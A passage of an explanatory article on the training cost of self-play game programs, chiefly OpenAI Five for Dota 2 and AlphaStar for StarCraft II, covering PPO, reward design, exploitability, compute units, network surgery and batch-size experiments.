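# The cost of learning strategy games by self-play: Dota 2, StarCraft II and similar games

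## Self-play, strategy games and how training cost is counted

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. IBM researchers used it in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later used it to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, according to DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019). In 2019 self-play spread to commercial video games with professional players. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had first learned from human games, reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II. Both needed training runs that were unusually large for the time. Later programs for other strategy games have used a small fraction of that computation, so it is unclear how much the 2019 results depended on the amount of computation rather than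 on how it was used.

### What the two games ask of a player

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and the teams start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building inside the other team's base. Players earn gold by killing enemy heroes and weak computer-controlled units, and they spend it on items that make their hero stronger. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the game is hard for a program. A team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to infer what the other team is doing. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and their program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At each decision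 it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, while a chess player has around 35 legal moves and a Go player around 250. The five heroes also have to act together, and when a joint attack succeeds it is hard to tell whose action made it work.

In its main competitive form, StarCraft II is a game between two players. Each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings, gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to send units across the map to scout and remember what they found. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) report in *AlphaStar Unplugged* that the average game lasts about 11 minutes, or 15,000 ticks of the game's internal clock. In that time a player takes thousands of actions, managing an economy and up to hundreds of units at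 once.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26. An earlier paper, *StarCraft II* (2017), gives about 10^8 for the same game because it assumes a point-and-click interface. AlphaStar's interface combines what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look next into a single action. A count of actions therefore depends on the interface as much as on the game, so the ratio of StarCraft's 10^26 to Dota's 80,000 doesn't measure how much harder StarCraft is.

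### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At every step the program, or agent, receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes gets a reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The simplest reward in a strategy game is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ends.

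With a reward that sparse, a win after 20,000 decisions doesn't directly show which of them helped. The network therefore has a second output, the value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come from the current position. Suppose the estimated chance of winning is 50 percent, a value of 0, and rises to 70 percent, a value of 0.4, after the agent launches an attack. The attack then has an advantage of 0.4, the amount by which it turned out better than expected. Policy gradient methods, which both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar use, raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. Designers can also add hand-chosen rewards for events along the way, such as gaining resources, a technique called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, but the agent may learn to hoard resources instead of finishing the game.

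The agent also needs an opponent. A fixed opponent soon becomes too easy or stays too hard, and professionals will not play millions of games. Self-play provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, for as many games as the available machines can run. A program that imitates people can use games they have already played, but a self-play program has to generate its own, which is expensive because every move takes computing time.

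### Going round in circles

Training against an opponent of equal strength can still fail to improve an agent. DeepMind illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the agent currently favors rock. The next version, which trains against it, learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the third goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so progress looks steady, but after three rounds the agent is back where it began. Such strategies are called non-transitive because A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that plain self-play works well in transitive games, where players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but can cycle in non-transitive ones. StarCraft II has many such cycles, since each type of army has another type that counters it.

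One answer is fictitious self-play, which adapts a procedure the mathematician G. W. Brown published in 1951. The agent looks for the best response to the average of all its past versions, instead of the latest one. In this example, the agent again starts with rock, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The best response to rock is paper. The record is then half rock and half paper, against which paper earns 0.5 a game on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent stays with paper. Once the record holds one rock and two papers, scissors and paper both earn a third of a point, and scissors soon earns more. The agent still cycles through the three moves, but each new choice changes the record less, and the record gradually approaches one third of each.

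This mixture settles down, while the latest version may keep changing. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. However, the theory assumes exact or nearly exact best responses, which a neural network with limited training may not find.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy receives on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of rock, paper, scissors is zero.

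Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player *i* as

δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)),

where vᵢ* is the value of the game to that player, πᵢ is the player's policy and b(πᵢ) is the best response to it. Exploitability is the average of δ over the players. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. Mixing rock and paper equally brings it down to 0.5, and playing all three equally brings it to 0.

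Ordinary match results can completely miss an agent's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning method to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. A near-optimal opponent beat it by 0.72 points a game. A best-responding opponent would have beaten it by about 2.4 points a game, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acted at random. The near-optimal opponent won less because it played safe instead of looking for weaknesses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves.

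Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible games, and Go has something like 10^170 decision points. Researchers usually freeze the agent instead and train a second one to beat it. The attacker's winnings give a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. A better attacker might win more, so a failed attack proves little. Exploitability is also an incomplete measure of strength, because it ignores how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable, by the formula, as a program that always resigns.

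### Rating scales

Most papers report strength as a rating, a number chosen so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the Elo system, used in chess, a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91 percent.

StarCraft II's matchmaking rating (MMR) runs from roughly 0 to 7,000. A rating of 3,500 puts a player in the top 22 percent, by the count of Mathieu and colleagues. In the model that Blizzard, the game's publisher, gave Vinyals and colleagues, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 76 percent of games. OpenAI used TrueSkill, a related rating system, and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to 0. On that scale, a player with a lead of about 8.3 points wins 80 percent of games. A hand-written script that could beat beginners was rated around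 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254. The gap between those two ratings is about eighteen times the gap that gives an 80 percent win rate.

Ratings from different scales are not interchangeable, even when the scales share a name. For AlphaStar's internal experiments, Vinyals and colleagues give an "Elo" formula with the constant *e* in place of 10, under which a 400-point lead means only a 73 percent chance of winning. The normal-curve approximation they give next to it yields 84 percent. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If no player in it knows how to exploit an agent's weakness, the agent's rating will not reflect that weakness. And because ratings place all players on one line, they cannot show a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors would all end up with the same rating if they played one another.

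### Units of cost

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training runs involve so many that researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) likens the petaflop/s-day to the kilowatt-hour. Both are a rate multiplied by a time, so 100 petaflop/s-days could be one day on a very large cluster or 100 days on a smaller one.

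There are two common ways to estimate such a figure. The first is to count the operations the network needs for each training example and multiply by the number of examples. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training and the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. OpenAI usually assumes that this share is a third for GPUs, the graphics chips that do most neural network training. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058. The two methods do not always agree this closely. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three, so a gap of that size between two systems may be only estimation error.

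When a paper gives only its hardware and training time, the natural unit is the device-day, which is one chip running for one day. Each agent in AlphaStar's training used 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 44 days, or 1,408 device-days. Such figures are useful for comparison only between similar chips, and they depend on what counts as a device. Vinyals and colleagues count a unit with eight cores as one TPU, so counting cores instead would give a number eight times as large.

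Environment steps measure an agent's experience rather than the computation used to train it. In one step, the agent observes the game and acts. The number of steps it needs to reach a given level indicates its sample efficiency, or how much skill it gains per unit of play. Step counts are hard to compare between systems because the length of a step depends on the system's design. OpenAI Five acted every 0.13 seconds, while AlphaStar chose when to observe the game again, after 0.37 seconds on average. Step counts also don't reflect the size of the network that processes each step.

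Dollars are the only unit that can combine every kind of training cost, but they are also the least stable. The same training run gets cheaper as chips improve, and a company that owns its machines may pay much less than the public rental price.

### Four things "the cost" can mean

Most published figures cover only the final training run. Berner and colleagues say this is because the final run is by far the easiest part to count. The total for the whole project is larger, because it includes trial experiments and failed runs. The two are harder to separate when a team changes its software partway through training and keeps the partly trained network instead of starting again, because the final run then includes some of the experimentation.

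Simulating the game also costs money, but FLOP counts tend to leave this out because Dota 2 and StarCraft II run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of the money went on the GPUs that updated the network, 30 percent on the GPUs that chose moves in the training games, 30 percent on the CPUs that ran those games and 10 percent on overhead. Their total in petaflop/s-days covers only the GPUs that updated the network, so it leaves out about 70 percent of the spending. Similarly, each AlphaStar agent had 16,000 training matches in progress at once on the equivalent of 4,200 CPU cores, which a count of TPUs leaves out.

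Programs also use computation during a match. AlphaStar needed little. A single high-end consumer GPU was enough to play against people online, because the network chose its actions directly from its observations of the game. Chess and Go programs have traditionally used more. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design, which combines a search function that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. Test-time search of this kind makes a program stronger but requires computation in every game, whereas training is done once, so a program that relies on search can take little computation to train and still need a lot to play.

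## OpenAI Five: Dota 2 with a standard algorithm at large scale

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard, general-purpose algorithm it had published in 2017, and ran it on a very large number of machines. Its researchers had expected that games with tens of thousands of steps would require new methods, something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets long-range goals for another. After the program beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". However, the inputs, rewards and scripts used with PPO contained a good deal of human knowledge about Dota.

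### The network

OpenAI Five's policy is a network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 84 percent of them belong to a 4,096-unit LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The program needs this memory because most of the map is hidden at any given moment. Five copies of the network each control one of the five heroes. The copies have identical parameters but separate memories, and an extra input identifies the hero each one controls. They can't send each other messages, but the final version pools part of their processed inputs.

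At each step a copy receives about 16,000 numbers directly from the game rather than from the screen. They include the position and health of each visible unit. The copy then picks a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. If the action needs a target, it also picks one of up to 189 units or a point on a nine-by-nine grid. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second. The value estimate also uses the output of the same LSTM.

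### One training cycle

The cycle begins on the CPUs that run the games. Berner and colleagues used between 80,000 and 172,800 of them, depending on the stage of the project. The CPUs send each observation to a separate pool of 500 to 1,440 GPUs, which run the network on observations in batches of about 60 and send back actions. The games run at about half normal speed because each machine can then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

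After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, a game machine sends its record of observations, actions and rewards to one of the optimizer GPUs. Each optimizer stores recent data in an experience buffer, draws 120 random samples of 16 consecutive steps from it, and calculates how the parameters should change. The system averages these changes across all the optimizers and applies the average on each one. OpenAI used between 480 and 1,536 optimizers, so at the peak a single update used 120 × 16 × 1,536 = 2,949,120 steps. The smallest updates used about a million.

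After every 32 updates, the optimizers publish a new version of the parameters to a central store. The GPUs that choose actions fetch the latest version about once a minute, and games in progress continue with it, so one long training game can use dozens of successive versions of the network.

Early in the project, the game machines sent data only after a game ended. A game could take two hours, and by then the optimizers had made thousands of updates. Updates calculated from such old data were often useless or harmful. Sending short pieces keeps the data fresh, but hardly any of those pieces include the end of a game, so the optimizers usually have to estimate the value of an action without the game's result.

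### How an action gets credit

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, had worked out the method that OpenAI Five uses for this. It starts with the surprise at each step, meaning the amount by which things turned out better than the value estimate V had predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The estimated advantage of an action adds up the surprises that follow it, with less and less weight on later ones:

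Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights fall. At λ = 0 only the next step counts, so the estimate is steady but directly includes any error in V. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel out, leaving the rewards that actually followed minus V(sₜ). Errors in V then do no systematic harm, but the estimate varies with all the luck in the rest of the game. OpenAI set λ to 0.95.

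Take again an attack that raises the value estimate from 0 to 0.4, and suppose the estimate climbs to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.4 over three steps, with no rewards and no further surprises. If γ is 1, for simplicity, the surprises are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The action that began the attack gets an advantage of

0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.1 ≈ 0.38.

With λ = 0 it would get only 0.1, and with λ = 1 the full 0.4.

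At λ = 0.95 the weights shrink so quickly that a surprise ten seconds after an action counts for only about 2 percent of its size. An action whose benefits come much later can therefore get credit only if V has already learned to rate the resulting position highly. How far ahead V counts rewards depends on γ, and OpenAI lengthened this horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. When it introduced the program, OpenAI (2018) pointed out that the longest setting in the original PPO paper halved the weight of a reward every half second, while OpenAI Five's setting at the time halved it every five minutes. Nobody had previously shown that this existing algorithm could learn over such long periods.

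### How far each update may go

An advantage shows whether to make an action more or less likely, but not by how much. The data also come from a slightly older policy, and they become a poor guide once the new policy differs much from it. In PPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by tracking the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action:

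ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

Training then maximizes the average, over the batch, of

min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose the attack with probability 0.10, and the attack's advantage is 0.38. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 1.2 × 0.38 = 0.456. Raising it to 0.15 would give 0.57 without clipping, but the clipped term stays at 0.456 and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Going beyond 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the objective until new data arrive. If the advantage were −0.38 instead, lowering the probability below 0.08 wouldn't increase the objective either. But if an update had mistakenly raised the probability to 0.15, the smaller term would be the unclipped −0.57, so the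 optimizer could still improve the objective by lowering the probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without a limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, because training went badly wrong on one task. The networks in these tests had two layers of 64 units each, and OpenAI kept the same rule and ε for a network of 159 million parameters.

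PPO also trains the value estimate and adds a small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities, which helps keep the policy from settling on the same few actions too early. Berner and colleagues considered other approaches at the start of the project, including Q-learning and evolutionary methods, and PPO was the first to show progress. They did not compare the alternatives at full scale, so another algorithm might have needed less computation.

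### Opponents

OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current version and 20 percent against past versions. The past versions were there to stop it from forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer used. Each past version *i* has a quality score qᵢ, and the system picks it with probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). When the current agent beats it, the score falls by

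0.01 / (Npᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. When the past version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how rarely the system picks some opponents, so on average a score falls in proportion to how reliably the current agent wins. Old versions that have become easy drop out of the mix, while those that still cause trouble remain.

This resembles fictitious self-play, but most games are against the latest version, and OpenAI entered that version in matches rather than an average of all versions. The mathematical guarantee for the average therefore does not apply. The method could leave a weakness that neither the current agent nor its predecessors could exploit.

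### A reward built by Dota players

OpenAI's team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. Each hero earned 5 points for a win and 6 for destroying a barracks, an important enemy building. A hero lost 1 point for dying and earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold, so 1,000 gold earned more than a win. A hero also lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so much.

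Three adjustments kept these numbers from distorting play too badly:

- Each hero's reward was reduced by the average reward of the enemy team. Without this, both teams could have scored well by collecting gold in peace.
- All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 percent for every ten minutes of game time. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that the last stage would otherwise have dominated learning.
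- A setting named team spirit, τ, mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, τ = 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. At τ = 1 all five get 0.2.

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. The low early values gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions while it was learning to fight, and the higher values later rewarded sacrifices for the team.

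Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the hand-written script's rating of about 105, but needed far more games to get there than an agent with the full reward. The hand-chosen rewards therefore weren't strictly necessary to reach that level, but it is unknown whether an agent could have become a champion without them.

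OpenAI also added random variation to the self-play games. In March 2017 an early agent for one-on-one Dota beat other programs but played poorly against people, who played in ways it had not encountered in training. The team began to vary the heroes' health, speed and starting level at random in training, and the agent started to beat people. OpenAI Five trained with similar variations, including random changes to the items its heroes bought. The list of likely items for each hero came from human games and was the only human game data in the system.

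### The size of the run

OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days between June 30, 2018 and April 22, 2019. By the day of the championship match, it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimate and its error range cover only the optimizer GPUs. The total includes months of training on older versions of the game and the network, because OpenAI kept modifying the same agent instead of starting again. A later run from scratch needed much less compute.

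The agent played about 45,000 years of Dota in total, or 250 years per day of training. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) pairs this total with 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, but those machine counts describe the smaller system of June 2018. OpenAI (2018) estimated that the June version had taken 11 petaflop/s-days to train and the version that played in early August 2018 had taken 35.

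### From defeat to the world championship

OpenAI Five lost to professionals several times before it beat them. The table gives its main public and private matches against strong players, as Berner and colleagues list them.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
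| August 23, 2018 | Team of Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The two defeats in late August took place at The International, Dota's world championship. Six days earlier, OpenAI had dropped a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. The extra couriers had supplied constant healing and let the program attack without pause. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the losses to too little training, remaining bugs and leftover scripts rather than to the rule change.

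OpenAI credits the turnaround to eight times as much training compute, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute because the team also changed the system. On August 26, three days after the second defeat, it doubled the size of the LSTM, another form of scaling, which raised the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Over the following months it also made improvements unrelated to scale, adding new inputs and letting the network decide when to buy a dead hero back into the game, a choice that a script had made before.

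OG had won The International in 2018 but was no longer the strongest team by April 2019, and the reinforcement learning blogger Alex Irpan (2019) found it around 11th in one ranking. Two games are also a small sample, since a team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time. OpenAI Five's record against professional teams from October on is better evidence. It won all twelve listed games, although some used fixed or identical lineups.

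None of the teams had much time to study the program. After the match, OG player N0tail said his team would win at least one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. He thought the program had flaws in how it handled vision, the contest over which parts of the map each team can see.

OpenAI tested this possibility by opening the program to the public from April 18 to 21 in an event called the OpenAI Five Arena, where 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 percent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after hero selection. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

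The distribution of the losses is more informative than the average. Ten of the 42 losses came against a single team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that this team won its ten games in a row. A team with a 1 percent chance of winning each game would almost never do that by luck, so this team was either exceptionally strong or had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. Most of the other teams were not professionals and had only four days to look for weaknesses, so the Arena results show that weaknesses were hard for the public to find but give little evidence of how many there were.

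### Was the contest fair?

Critics objected most to how the program received information. A human player has to move the camera and click on units to learn their exact health or items, while OpenAI Five got everything visible to its team at every step. Canaan and colleagues cite an article in Motherboard that called this "basically cheating" and compared the program to a team with programmable mice and telepathy. OpenAI replied that the program had no information unavailable to people, that the project was about strategy rather than vision, and that drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. Berner and colleagues don't believe the difference biased the matches much, but they report no test with restricted inputs.

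Another complaint was that the program reacted too quickly. The June 2018 version took 80 milliseconds on average. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds before the August match and saw no change in how the program played, which it took as a sign that teamwork mattered more than reflexes. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, with a range of 167 to 267, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests.

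These averages understate the program's advantage. A person in a fight also has to understand what has happened, decide what to do and aim the mouse, whereas OpenAI Five picks its target from a list and never misses a click. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose comments Canaan and colleagues discuss, noticed that even with the 200-millisecond delay, the program interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. Irpan found its play against OG more believable and closer to that of a person with very good mechanical skills.

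Scripts also chose which items to buy and in what order to improve each hero's abilities, controlled the courier, and decided which items to keep ready for use. Berner and colleagues think the agent would have become stronger if it had learned these things itself, but say they left the scripts in because it was already superhuman. That is plausible, but the scripts also meant that the agent never had to work out a sensible plan for spending its gold, which is a large part of what a human player learns.

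OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the human teams had to choose from the same 17. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper from the Chinese company Tencent, calls the hero pool the program's main limitation. OpenAI also excluded a few items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering.

The small pool made the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes, much easier for the agent. OpenAI didn't train it to draft. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to compute the agent's estimated chance of winning with each one. At each turn, a search picked the hero that gave the agent the best estimated chance if the opponent replied perfectly. In the first game against OG, that estimate rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after OG's first choice.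 With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairings, too many to list.

The hero draft can decide a game. In the match of August 5, 2018, OpenAI Five estimated its chances at 95 and 76 percent in the two games for which it chose its own heroes, and it won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad lineup, and OpenAI Five estimated its chances at 2.9 percent and lost.

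OpenAI tried to expand the hero pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but the program's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable, but then retired the program from competition. No later system appears to have beaten professionals at Dota 2 with all of its heroes, and the 2025 review still uses OpenAI Five as its example for the game.

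## What OpenAI's own experiments measured about compute

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of its code. It surpassed the first agent with about a fifth of the computation. Much of the first run's computation had therefore gone into working out how to train such an agent while the game and the program kept changing. OpenAI also ran smaller experiments that varied one part of the training system at a time, which give a rough idea of how much extra machines helped.

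### Changing a network without restarting it

During the first run, Berner and colleagues kept adding items, heroes and inputs and revising their training methods. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions of Dota 2 with different rules. The team faced such a change about every two weeks, while training an agent to a high level took months. They moved to one new version only eight days before the match against OG. Starting again after each change would have taken far too much time and money, so they edited the trained network and continued from there, which they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, not counting many failed attempts.

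After an edit, the agent should play exactly as it did before. Let E be the program that turns a game state s into the network's inputs, and let π be the policy. With hats for the new versions, the condition is

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s.

In any situation, the new network has to give each action the same probability as the old one did, even if it has more inputs or parameters.

When an edit only adds something to the network, setting some of the new weights to zero keeps the network's output unchanged. Suppose two units in one layer output 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 4 and adds the results to get 10. The engineers add a third unit with random incoming weights, and it outputs 7. If the next layer multiplies that output by 0, the total is still 10. Training can later change the zero to a more useful value. The incoming weights have to be random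 because new units with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn to do different things.

Some edits could not meet the condition exactly. An LSTM feeds its output back into itself, so when the team doubled its size, setting the new weights to zero would have kept the new units identical throughout training. The team instead used small random weights, as large as possible without visibly lowering the agent's rating. New rules and actions also change the game, so the team phased many of them in by raising the share of training games that used them from 0 to 100 percent. It learned to do this after abruptly letting the agent, rather than a script, decide when to buy dead heroes back into the game. The agent made worse decisions than the script, then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buybacks.

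Working out by hand which parameters to keep was slow and error-prone. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this step by tracing which inputs affect which parameters. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, their program carried over 98.68 percent of the parameters, and the tracing took about 38 seconds.

### Rerun

OpenAI trained its second agent, Rerun, from May 18 to July 12, 2019. The team kept the game version and the network fixed and changed only four training settings during the run. Rerun's TrueSkill rating reached 210 after 13 days, 232 after 20, 245 after 33 and 258 after 42, above the 254 of the agent that had beaten OG. By the end, Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The run used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while the first agent had used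 770 petaflop/s-days by the day of the OG match.

Rerun was already beating OpenAI Five and still improving when OpenAI stopped it, so this recipe needed less than 150 petaflop/s-days to match OpenAI Five. But Berner and colleagues list no matches between Rerun and professional players, and Rerun's high win rate against OpenAI Five is weaker evidence of skill than a record against many different teams would be.

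OpenAI also used Rerun to estimate what surgery saved. Twenty restarts at two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. At 150 petaflop/s-days each, they would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, compared with the 820 that OpenAI Five had used when OpenAI switched it off. This overstates the saving because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes.

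OpenAI also could not have trained its champion with only 150 petaflop/s-days from the start. Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run, which produced the final code, inputs and settings. The team didn't have the resources to test settings in separate full-size runs, so it tried them on the main agent and reversed the ones that failed. In the last days before The International in 2018, it repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in the hope of a sudden improvement. Team members later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

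Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count Rerun as a fivefold gain in efficiency within two months. They add that some of the extra compute in the first run was due to Valve's frequent changes to the game, but that this share is hard to quantify. The fivefold gain therefore reflects both better training methods and a game that stayed the same.

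Someone who already has the final code and settings can expect to use roughly as much compute as Rerun did. A team that takes on a new game has to work out its own code and settings, which takes more than the 770 petaflop/s-days used to train OpenAI Five.

### Why the first agent fell behind

OpenAI Five leveled off at a lower skill level than Rerun later reached. Surgery preserved the agent's skill at each change, but something in its long training history seems to have limited how much further it could improve.

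One possible explanation is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the term when an agent trained on two tasks in sequence does worse on the second than an agent trained only on that task. OpenAI Five had learned a long series of slightly different versions of the game, while Rerun had learned only the last. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) links the problem to performance plateaus and catalogs more than 50 ways to reduce it. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and the two runs also differed in their settings.

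Surgery also left obsolete parts in the network, because the method could rarely remove anything. While debugging a failed edit, a team member found 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment. Setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55 percent of its games against the unedited version, for reasons the team never worked out.

The first agent's training history had helped it in one way, though. When OpenAI first trained a new agent from scratch with every item available, the new agent got worse once it began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can pick up. The first agent had received this item only late in training, after its heroes had begun to share all their rewards equally. OpenAI removed the item, and the new agent's rating kept rising.

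### Larger batches

For its smaller experiments, OpenAI used a baseline system an eighth the size of Rerun's, with 64 optimizer GPUs, 64 GPUs to choose actions and 6,400 CPUs to run the games. OpenAI trained agents on the normal five-against-five game for about a week each. It could not repeat every experiment, but four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, which gives a rough margin of error.

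The first experiment varied the batch size, the number of game steps behind each update. The team enlarged all three groups of machines together, so a batch twice as large took about twice the computing power. It measured the benefit as

speedup(T) = (versions the baseline needs to first reach TrueSkill T) / (versions the altered run needs to first reach it),

where a version is one published set of parameters. A version takes about as long to produce with a large batch as with a small one, so a speedup of 2 means reaching the same skill in about half the time.

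Increasing the batch size from 122,880 steps to 983,040, the size Rerun used, let training reach a TrueSkill of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Because the larger batch required eight times the machines, it used 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much computation to reach that level. Based on this speedup, Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. The slower run would have used less than a third of the computation.

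To see why the returns shrink, it helps to think of each update as an estimate. The optimizers want to know which change to the network would improve its play on average, and they estimate this from a sample of game steps. With a small sample, luck dominates the estimate, and doubling the sample makes the update almost twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, more data adds little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked this out together with OpenAI's Dota team:

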